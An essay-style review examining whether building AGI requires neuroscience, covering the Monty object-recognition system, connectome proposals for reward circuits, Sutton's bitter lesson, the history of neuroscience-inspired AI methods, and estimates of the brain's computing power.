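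That pre-trained transformer matched Monty at naming objects from few examples, though not at judging their orientation. Leadholm and colleagues calculate that it took 528 million times as many operations to train as Monty. The ratio exaggerates Monty's advantage as a route to AGI, because nearly all of the transformer's training went into learning more than 21,000 categories of image, while Monty learned 77 objects. Monty also has a good deal of geometry built in. Its sensors measure depth and report the direction and curvature of each surface, so it doesn't have to learn that objects are three-dimensional. The computation it needs to recognise an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, which would become a serious problem for a system with as much knowledge as a person.

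The 2025 tests covered only single, stationary objects. The Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (April 2026) listed improvements in modelling objects made of other objects. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (Goria, 2026), a paper from outside the project, extended the system to moving objects. The test objects included four boxes that look and feel the same but have different hidden weights. In simulation, the extended system could identify a box after watching it fly through the air a few times. Goria took the equations of motion from standard mechanics. He didn't get the method from observing neurons, but he suggests how they might carry out part of the calculation and makes a prediction that recordings could test.

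That is typical of work at this level, where engineers fill the gaps in neuroscience with whatever works. Monty shows that an idea about the cortex can lead to a useful algorithm for recognising objects, but not that cortical columns use the same algorithm. Neuroscientists would still have to find out whether individual columns learn whole objects, and whether cells in their deeper layers track location as Hawkins proposes.

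### Mapping the circuits that supply rewards

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who co-founded the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks neuroscience can help AI most through the study of the brain's reward functions, the rules that determine which outcomes count as good and so what a system learns to do. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discusses the idea that these functions, rather than the brain's architecture, explain its abilities.

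In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose mapping the circuits that compute these rewards. They want the US government to spend $150 million over five years on complete connectomes of five small mammals with different social instincts. These would be a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Researchers could then compare the wiring to find circuits that encourage bonding or cooperation. Marblestone and Payne hope AI developers could use such circuits as models for reward functions that make AI systems behave well.

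The budget of $30 million per brain is well below Schons's estimate of the low hundreds of millions of dollars for a first mouse connectome. Payne leads E11 Bio, which is developing the protein labels that the plan relies on, so he knows the technology well but also has an interest in its success. No one has yet completely mapped any mammal's reward circuitry.

A connectome may also be less informative about these regions than about the cortex. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) points to dozens of signalling systems that use neuropeptides. These chemical messengers often originate in the steering subsystem and act on receptors spread widely through the brain. A map of synapses would miss much of this signalling. Marblestone and Payne plan to label cell types and major neurotransmitters, which would help, but researchers would still need experiments on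 living animals to learn what each circuit rewards.

The proposal also complicates Byrnes's argument that builders of AGI can skip most of the steering subsystem, which he expects to be the hardest part of the brain to understand. If the brain learns so well because of its rewards, they can't skip as much as he hopes. Byrnes partly concedes this in the discussion under his post, where he says the cortex needs signals from older regions, for example to mark human speech as worth attending to. He thinks human social instincts are unnecessary for AGI but would be very helpful to anyone trying to make it safe.

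### Does the cortex run one algorithm?

Byrnes and Hawkins both assume that the cortex does roughly the same computation everywhere. If so, engineers need to find only one algorithm, and they can run as many copies of it as they need. Copying the cortex would take much longer if vision, language and planning depended on hundreds of different algorithms.

Recent catalogues of cell types in the mouse brain offer some support. Neuroscientists once expected the cortex to be unusually diverse, and one 2004 estimate gave it as many as 1,000 cell types. Chen and Macosko report that the greatest diversity is in deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Different areas of the cortex share largely the same types. The review proposes that evolution enlarges learning regions by adding copies of existing circuits, and extends the steering subsystem by adding new kinds of cell. An innate behaviour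 such as swallowing might need specialised cells because dozens of muscles have to contract in sequence and in coordination with breathing.

This is better evidence that innate behaviours need special machinery than that the cortex runs a single algorithm. Regions with the same cell types could still run different algorithms, just as engineers can build very different devices from the same parts. The cortex also varies from place to place. Its fourth layer is thick in the primary visual area and barely visible in the primary motor area. Chen and Macosko interpret such differences as adjustments to a common design, which is possible, but cell types alone can't show whether an adjustment is minor or changes the computation. Their review also isn't independent support for Byrnes, since they credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping with the writing.

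Monty offers another way to test the assumption, because engineers can give the same module different jobs and see how many it can do. Hawkins's theory claims that columns use reference frames to represent everything from a cup to mathematics. So far, Monty's published results concern physical objects. Leadholm and colleagues designed the modules so that touch modules could share evidence with vision modules, but left demonstrating this for later work. A module that learned language or mathematics with the same algorithm would be much stronger evidence that such an algorithm can be general.

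Byrnes's argument would hold even if the cortex used five or ten algorithms rather than one. Understanding them would take more research, but still far less than explaining every cell. Evidence from outside neuroscience also supports the claim that a general learning algorithm can be simple. Transformers learn language, images and computer code with much the same design, and, as Asterisk notes, that design draws little from the brain.

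## The case that AI does not need neuroscience

If transformers owe so little to the brain, engineers may be able to build AGI without learning anything more from neuroscientists. People who take this view point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping. Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model for designing artificial intelligence* (2020) makes this comparison and adds that most artificial neural networks learn by mathematical methods that living tissue would struggle to carry out. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said on a panel that engineers could take inspiration from biology but shouldn't simply copy it, because retracing evolution would be very difficult (Scienceline, *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, 2017).

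Byrnes would agree with most of that, but people who take the engineering view doubt that even the brain's algorithms are worth waiting for.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. His explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but a typical project is too short for researchers to notice, so they work as though their computers will never improve. The quickest way to improve a program is then to build in what people know about the task. This helps at first but later holds the program back, because the added knowledge makes the method more complicated and less able to use extra computing power.

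Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models that did far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with networks that learn their own features.

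Sutton argues against building in knowledge about the world or introspective ideas about how people think, neither of which is the same as neuroscience. His argument does count against Monty, whose designers built in reference frames and surface geometry, because he names space and objects among the things a system should discover for itself. Copying the cortex's learning rule, if anyone finds it, would be consistent with his argument, since learning and search are the two methods he thinks can scale without limit. His computer vision example even includes a built-in structure that survived, convolution, which engineers took from studies of the visual cortex.

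### Which way the ideas travelled

The first and clearest idea AI took from neuroscience was the model neuron, which was useful to engineers even though it described real neurons badly. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple switches and showed that networks of them could compute logical functions. Their paper was the only work cited in John von Neumann's 1945 design for the digital computer, as the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano notes in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. Frank Rosenblatt later turned the model neuron into a machine that could learn, and neural networks still store what they learn in the strengths of their connections. Yet the historian Matthew Cobb calls the model "complete rubbish" as biology in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

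Convolution plainly came to AI from neuroscience, but its most valuable feature contradicts what the neuroscientists found. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the cat's visual cortex and found cells that each respond to a pattern of light in one small part of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field. Kunihiko Fukushima based a layered network on their findings in 1980, and by 1989 LeCun and colleagues had trained a network of this kind to read handwritten digits. Fukushima treated the cells in a layer as shifted copies of one another, although Hubel and Wiesel had reported receptive fields that varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. This false assumption lets a network use the same weights everywhere in an image. A detector for a patch five pixels square has 25 weights, so separate detectors at 10,000 positions would need 250,000, while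 shifted copies of one detector need only 25.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning has a more tangled history. The algorithm learns V(x), a prediction of the total future reward from situation x, with later rewards counting for less. When the learner moves from x to a new situation y and collects a reward r, it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(y) − V(x)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. The learner then adjusts V(x) to shrink the error. Suppose γ is 1 and the learner expects 10 points from its current position. If it gains 2 points and now expects another 11, the new total is 13, which is 3 more than it predicted, so it raises the earlier prediction without waiting for the game to end.

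Hassabis and colleagues trace this algorithm to conditioning experiments, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food can come to respond to a sound that predicts the light. Sutton and Andrew Barto knew those experiments and published a model of conditioning in 1981. But Sutton's general account of TD learning appeared only in 1988, after they had spent years clarifying the engineering problem while the animal data stayed largely the same. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, describe how researchers who knew both fields later noticed, in the mid-1990s, that some dopamine neurons signal whether an animal got more or less reward than it expected, which is what δ measures.

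Psychology helped to inspire the algorithm, which researchers then used to explain dopamine neurons. *NeuroAI and Beyond* lists dopamine among the neuroscience findings that engineers turned into algorithms, but the same passage acknowledges that Sutton and Barto formalised the signal independently.

Researchers also developed a later version of TD learning in AI before finding evidence for it in the brain. The standard algorithm predicts the average reward. In the distributional version, some predictors give extra weight to good surprises and predict above the average, while others give extra weight to bad ones and predict below it. Together they represent the range of likely rewards. Computer scientists adopted this version because it played Atari games better. Dabney and his colleagues then examined recordings of dopamine cells in mice that received unpredictable amounts of water. Each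 cell had a break-even amount that left its firing unchanged, and this amount differed between cells. As the theory predicts, cells that amplified good surprises had higher break-even amounts. The team could also reconstruct the range of rewards from the cells' firing.

In experience replay, a program stores past experiences and learns from them repeatedly. DeepMind used the technique in a system that learned to play Atari games, and Hassabis and colleagues write that it was "directly inspired" by theories of memory in which the hippocampus records an event quickly and replays it during rest, so that the cortex can learn from it slowly. The classic paper they cite for this dates from 1995, but Lin's *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992) had already named and tested experience replay. Ordinary reinforcement learning used each experience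 once and threw it away, which Lin thought wasteful when some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are costly. DeepMind's researchers may well have had the hippocampus in mind when they adopted the method, but Lin, an engineer, had reached it without help from those theories.

A better example from Hassabis and colleagues is elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for learning new tasks without losing old ones. Neuroscientists had found that some synapses strengthened by learning become harder to change, and that reversing the strengthening makes animals forget the task. Engineers copied this by slowing changes to the weights that matter most to earlier tasks.

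Resemblances of this kind are also easy to find after the fact. Dropout, for example, is a technique that switches off random units during training. Hassabis and colleagues say it was inspired by the irregular firing of neurons, while Buonomano compares it to the failure of synapses.

The transformer matters most for current AI. For each word in its input, it multiplies the numbers that represent that word by the numbers that represent every other word, and the results determine how much information it takes from each. Its designers called this attention. Murray argues in *The promise of NeuroAI* that neuroscientists discovered the mechanism first and computer scientists rediscovered it. If so, computer scientists still didn't get it from neuroscience. Buonomano thinks even the resemblance is weak, because neuroscientists use "attention" for the way expectations and intentions adjust the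 processing of information, and because multiplying one set of activity by another would be awkward to do with neurons.

Transformers also lack the feedback connections found throughout the brain. They process all the words of their input together and need numerical tags to keep track of the order. A decade ago, many researchers expected progress in language to come from recurrent networks, which do have feedback. Those networks were hard to train because the error signal faded or exploded as it travelled back through a long sequence. Transformers solved this problem by removing the recurrence, which made them less like a brain.

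### What AI does in late 2026

Systems built on this design now pass professional examinations, and as agents they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that deep learning was solving scientific problems that had stumped people for decades, and by late 2026 AI had settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Developers got these abilities without examining neural circuits, by training transformers on enormous amounts of data, adding reinforcement learning and using more and more computation, much as Sutton's essay recommends.

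These systems still learn by adjusting connection weights and use reinforcement learning, both of which draw on ideas that AI took from neuroscience and psychology decades ago. The record therefore supports a moderate version of the engineering view. AI borrowed a few broad ideas from these fields early on, but its largest recent advances have needed very little from either.

### Replies from neuroscience

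In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues argued that the number of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast and that very few would work. Since the brain was the only proof that any did, they thought it made sense to look there first. They also argued that neuroscience could validate algorithms. If an algorithm performs poorly but neuroscientists find that it is central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to keep working on it.

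The first argument is weaker now that engineers can study and improve another kind of system with broad intellectual abilities. The second is still reasonable, but the distributional version of TD learning is a weak example of it, because the method was already doing well on Atari games before anyone looked for it in mice.

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) had 27 authors, including Hawkins, Marblestone and LeCun, despite LeCun's warning against copying biology. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They suggested starting with simple animals such as worms and flies and working up to primates. They argued that abstract thought is a recent addition to much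 older skills of perception and movement, so most of the work of building general AI should lie in matching animals, with a considerably smaller step from there to human intelligence.

AI has not developed in that order. AI systems do research mathematics, yet according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. This gap in robotics may well be a good place to apply neuroscience, but it is weak evidence that AGI needs neuroscience, because a system can evidently acquire a great deal of abstract skill without first acquiring an animal's physical competence.

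Jacob Cannell replies instead that deep learning is already a form of brain reverse engineering. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay based on hardware figures from 2021, he argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for a learning machine of its size and energy supply, so anyone building an efficient machine for the same tasks should end up with something similar. He points out that networks trained on natural images learn features in their first layers like those in the primary visual cortex, and that some develop separate processing streams, as the brain does.

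This is good evidence that a task constrains its solutions, but it doesn't do much to show that engineers need neuroscience, because the networks developed those features through training, without anyone copying them from a brain. Murray quotes a similar point from Sam Gershman, a critic of NeuroAI, who thinks the strongest constraints on algorithms come from the problems they have to solve. Cannell also expects approaches that are unlike the brain to fail. If Buonomano is right about transformers, that prediction is wrong. If transformers do count as brain-like, the term covers almost any neural network and is little help in deciding what to build next.

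### What brains still do better

*NeuroAI and Beyond* argues that AI should borrow more from neuroscience, partly because brains need less data, keep learning throughout life and use far less energy. All three differences are real, but they aren't equally important.

Comparisons between AI and a child who learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples usually leave out everything the child has already seen. Cannell counts human visual experience at one image a second, and at that rate a two-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has seen about 30 million images. Prior experience helps machines too. Pre-training allowed a transformer to match Monty at naming objects from few examples.

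The gap in language is wider. Cannell puts GPT-3's training text at about 100 billion words and an older person's lifetime total at about 10 billion. The human figure assumes five words every second for 64 years, day and night, so the true ratio must be well above ten.

He thinks AI has caught up in games. He says AlphaZero reached champion level at Go after 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. But he also describes its training as 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, or 4 million games. A later system, EfficientZero, learned Atari games to a human level from two hours of play. It replaced experience with computation by evaluating a huge number of simulated positions. Developers can do this where computation is cheap and a program can accurately predict the consequences of its actions. It is harder with a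 robot's hands or a rare disease.

The case for drawing on neuroscience is stronger for continual learning. A doctor learns from every patient, but developers usually fix a model's weights at the end of training, so it learns nothing lasting from its users. Developers have found ways around this, such as letting a model look up documents or giving it millions of words of recent material to read. Further training can add new knowledge but tends to damage the old, as it did in the pretrained model compared with Monty. *NeuroAI and Beyond* dismisses these methods as workarounds, but an employer only needs them to work well enough. They evidently do for a day of programming, though a job in which skill builds up over years would be a harder test.

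Neuroscience hasn't yet solved the problem either. Elastic weight consolidation is nine years old, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* still lists learning after deployment among AI's fundamental gaps. The roadmap recommends borrowing more fully from the brain, with a fast memory for single events, a slow one for general knowledge, and signals like the brain's chemical ones to control when and how much each part learns.

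The difference in energy use is the most dramatic. Training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, or some fifty times the figure Zador and colleagues gave for GPT-3. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, so the same electricity could run about 14,000 brains from birth to the age of 20. However, developers train a model once and then share it. Divided among 100 million users, 50 gigawatt-hours is half a kilowatt-hour each, about as much as a brain uses in a day. The comparison also leaves out the evolution that prepared the brain to learn.

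Running a model also uses energy, mostly to move weights between memory and processors, whereas the brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized model would need about 1,000 of the graphics chips available in 2021 just to hold its weights, but that the same chips could run about 1,000 copies at once. Each copy would use about a kilowatt, fifty times as much as a brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that is ten cents an hour, far below the minimum wage that Byrnes took as his limit. The extra power would matter much more in a battery-powered robot.

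### Programmes that bet on the brain

*NeuroAI and Beyond* sets out the broadest current plan, which came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about 70 researchers and programme managers. It calls for a coarse model of the whole mouse brain within five years, a primate brain within ten and a human brain within twenty, all for testing ideas about control and learning. Another long-term goal is a computer that matches today's large AI clusters on less than a kilowatt. A separate workshop, mentioned on The Transmitter's NeuroAI page, considered how to bring such research into the BRAIN Initiative, the US government's main neuroscience programme. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Harvard's Kempner Institute also work where neuroscience and AI overlap, and Intel continues to develop its spike-driven chips.

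Brain-inspired systems have so far achieved only modest results as AI. Fly simulations produce some plausible movements, and Monty recognises household objects. Intel's Loihi 2 chip saves a lot of energy on suitable tasks, but wider use will require algorithms designed for it from the start. None of these comes close to a transformer at general intellectual work. Buonomano also doubts that complete wiring diagrams will help much, because engineers know every connection and weight in ChatGPT and still don't understand how it works.

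Neuroscience also borrows a good deal from AI. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) describes a "gold rush" among neuroscientists who use language models to study the brain. Some now adjust a model until its internal activity looks more like brain recordings from people who are reading or listening. Brain research also has purposes besides improving AI. At a 2024 panel held by Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, the neuroscientist Dan Yamins argued that nobody will cure brain diseases with AI without doing neuroscience, even if AI needs no further inspiration from it.

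### Being practical against a competitor

Sandberg and Bostrom's warning that AI might overtake emulation now applies to every brain-based route to AGI. To be practical, such a route has to offer something that transformers won't provide sooner or more cheaply. A complete replacement for transformers does badly by that standard, because the human brain model in the 2026 roadmap is two decades away and AI systems improve from month to month.

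*NeuroAI and Beyond* defends brain-inspired research as insurance, because transformers may reach their limits in three years or in fifteen and somebody should have alternatives ready. That is sensible if a stall is likely and if neuroscience will supply the replacement. As evidence that neuroscience will supply it, the paper claims that academics, often informed by neuroscience, produced every major design and that industry only scaled them up. Its list of designs includes the transformer, but researchers at Google invented it by abandoning the more brain-like networks that came before.

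A more modest approach is to add single ideas from the brain to systems that already work. The roadmap's goals for the next five years include some of these, such as memory modules that learn at different speeds and fit into existing models. They are easy to test, and the test is fair because a developer can compare the same model with and without the module. If one of them let a transformer learn while in use without forgetting, companies could adopt it right away, long before anyone had finished a human connectome.

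## How the brain's computing power has been estimated

People began estimating how large a computer would match a brain long before anyone had mapped a brain. In 1950 Alan Turing wrote that estimates of the brain's memory ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He leaned towards the low end, and thought about 10<sup>9</sup> bits would let a machine pass as a person in a typed conversation. In a book published in 1958, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's speed instead. He assumed that each of 10 billion nerve cells receives about 14 separate signals a second, each carrying one bit, for a total of roughly 10<sup>11</sup> bits a second.

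In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much computation a robot would need to do the job of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second.

Most later estimates either count the brain's parts or scale up from one of them. Carlsmith calls these the mechanistic and functional methods. His 2020 report also examines a limit method based on the brain's energy supply and a communication method based on how fast the brain moves information.

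### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method depends on the assumption that a process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can then ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith therefore adds up the computation needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for any other kind of signalling.

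Carlsmith begins with the synapses. When a spike arrives, the simplest program adds the synaptic weight to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Published estimates suggest that a synapse's strength or a neuron's voltage carries only a few bits of information, so he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition, instead of the 32-bit numbers used in a standard FLOP.

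A more realistic program would follow the channels at the synapse as they open and close over the next 20 milliseconds or so. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100, to leave room for other complications. Multiplying the three quantities gives his range:

| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 |
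| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10,000 |

The number of FLOP needed per spike contributes a factor of 100 to the spread, as much as the other two quantities combined. It is also the hardest of the three to estimate, because nobody can count it without knowing which details of the synapse matter to behaviour. Neuroscientists know how to get a better synapse count, but that would shrink the range by a factor of ten at most.

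Many earlier estimates multiplied the number of synapses by the number of signals each handles per second. In 1989 Ralph Merkle multiplied 10<sup>15</sup> synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. In 1998 Nick Bostrom assumed 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and arrived at about 10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith thinks 100 spikes a second is far too high, given how much energy each spike uses. He also warns against being reassured by the rough agreement between such figures, because they share a method and would all be unreliable if it were wrong.

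### Deciding when to spike, and learning

The computation that determines whether a neuron spikes also matters to the estimate, even though there are thousands of synapses for every neuron. The formula counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives, which happens once every one to ten seconds. Most model neurons need updating at every time step, often 1,000 times a second or more, to check whether they have reached the threshold. The extra updates roughly make up for the smaller number of neurons.

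The cost depends on the model, and Carlsmith gives several examples for a brain of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons:

| Model neuron | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 100 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich model, which imitates many real firing patterns | 13 | 1,000 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks separate currents through the membrane | 120 | 10,000 | 10<sup>17</sup> |
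| Deep network trained to imitate one detailed cortical neuron | 10<sup>7</sup> | 1,000 | 10<sup>21</sup> |

He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more detailed than necessary and uses it as his upper limit. The deep network, built by Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020, would matter only if behaviour depends on complicated processing inside each neuron's dendrites.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. A simple rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity on either side might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, which again gives a maximum of 10<sup>17</sup>. He doesn't expect glia, gap junctions and the brain's other signalling systems to add much.

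The estimates for signalling at synapses, decisions to spike and learning therefore all have about the same range, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith explains that he didn't analyse them independently, so their agreement doesn't confirm the range. He started with one FLOP per spike, then noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover the rest. Strictly, the three ranges add up to between 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, but he considers the inputs too rough to justify that precision.

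### Reasons the count could be too low or too high

The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. If a simulation instead updates every synapse each millisecond, at one FLOP per update, 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses need 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as one FLOP per spike, for the same synapses doing the same thing. Schons's 2026 estimate for a brain of simple model neurons is also 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about what this way of counting gives, so it is not evidence that neuroscientists have found the brain to be more powerful than Carlsmith thought.

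Carlsmith regards the computation wasted on idle synapses as an engineering problem that better hardware could solve. If he is right, the lower count is a better estimate of the computation that the brain's abilities require, and the higher count is a better estimate of what a typical simulation uses.

Counting parts can also give a figure that is much too high. Carlsmith applies the method to a V100 graphics chip, as if he didn't know how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors, and its clock ticks about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, a model of the chip would need 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Simulating real chips transistor by transistor also takes far more computation than the chips themselves perform. A simulation of the 6502, an early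 microprocessor, ran at a thousandth of the chip's original speed on a computer with a clock about 1,000 times faster.

Neurons may be too small a unit for estimating the brain's computing power, just as transistors are too small a unit for the V100, whose arithmetic units are the better thing to count. One study suggests that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. The brain may use so many cells because each one is unreliable and averaging reduces the noise. A digital computer doesn't have this problem and could store the ten numbers directly. Carlsmith says this possibility would be his first priority for further research.

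Overall, he finds the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one. But because we don't know how the brain computes, an estimate could be too high or too low. If spikes and synapses leave out something essential, a model built from them won't match the brain however much computing power it has.

### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method avoids this problem by looking at what a part of the brain does. The retina is a natural place to start because neuroscientists know its inputs and outputs and have a fair idea of its job. It sends its results to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports an edge or some motion in one small patch of the scene. From his work on robot vision, he knew that a program needs about 100 calculations to detect either. People can't tell separate images apart when they arrive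 faster than about ten a second, so he had the program run ten times a second:

10<sup>6</sup> fibres × 100 calculations × 10 times a second = 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second

He took the brain to be about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded this up to 100,000 and reached 10<sup>14</sup>.

The first step leaves out much of what the retina does. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to huge changes in brightness. The second step depends on which property of the brain and retina one compares. Carlsmith tries several:

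| Basis of comparison | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10<sup>3</sup>–10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>13</sup> |
| Energy use | 4 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10<sup>3</sup>–10<sup>5</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>14</sup> |
| Synapses | 10<sup>5</sup>–10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> |

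Even the retina's mass is uncertain. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams. Moravec defended scaling by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 emulation roadmap, objected that the retina and the rest of the brain are built differently, and preferred to compare neurons. No scaling factor accounts for some other differences. For example, the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback connections.

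Newer models of the retina give much higher figures. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict how the retina's output cells spike in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that two such networks, one for salamander cells and one for primate cells, use 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s per cell. A whole retina would then need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and a whole brain would need 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>.

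These figures are even less reliable than Moravec's. The salamander network uses about 20 billion FLOP for each second it simulates, almost all of it in layers shared by all the cells. A typical experiment covers 5 to 15 cells, so the network uses about 2 billion FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith assumes the network could cover 2,500 cells, which reduces the figure to about 10 million FLOP/s per cell. His choice of how many cells share the network therefore changes the estimate 200-fold.

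The networks are meant to predict each cell's spikes, including details that the rest of the brain may ignore, whereas Moravec's program only had to extract useful information from an image. An AGI would need the useful information, so his approach is more relevant to estimating how much computing power an AGI would need, even though he underestimated how much the retina does.

### Scaling up from the visual cortex

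Carlsmith also tries the functional method on the visual cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It needs 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

To scale this up to the whole brain, he has to guess how much of the brain's capacity goes into classifying images. He also has to allow for what the program can't do, since people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. For his middle estimate, he assumes that the task takes up 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. He supposes that a program fully equal to a person would need 100 times as much computation, or 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. Dividing that by the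 share of the brain gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. More and less generous assumptions widen the range to between 10<sup>13</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". Better measurements might not help much, because the visual cortex has no fixed portion devoted to naming objects. In mice, the same neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate also depends on the choice of program, since an advanced one that locates objects as well as naming them uses about 300 times as much computation per image.

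Estimates based on other brain functions are lower. In 2019 Eric Drexler took a speech recogniser that needs 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s and assumed that speech recognition uses at least a thousandth of the brain's capacity, which implies about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. Using a translation program, he got 10<sup>13</sup>. These estimates also depend on guesses about how the brain divides its capacity among tasks, so they don't show that the visual estimate is too high. Taken together, they are weak evidence that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s isn't much too low.

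### The ceiling set by energy

The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts. According to Landauer's principle, a physical system that erases one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasing here means losing the ability to work out the system's earlier state. A computer that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, has erased information, because many other pairs of numbers have the same sum.

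The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum energy per bit is:

1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules

The brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore perform at most about 10<sup>21</sup> of these a second. Real multiplier circuits also erase bits in their intermediate steps, about 512 for each 8-bit multiplication in an efficient design, which lowers the maximum to around 10<sup>19</sup>.

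The limit of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s would be firm if the brain performed FLOPs, but the brain may use other kinds of operations. In theory, a system can carry out any computation while erasing very little information, as long as it keeps enough to run the steps backwards. A brain that worked this way could do things that an ordinary computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s to reproduce.

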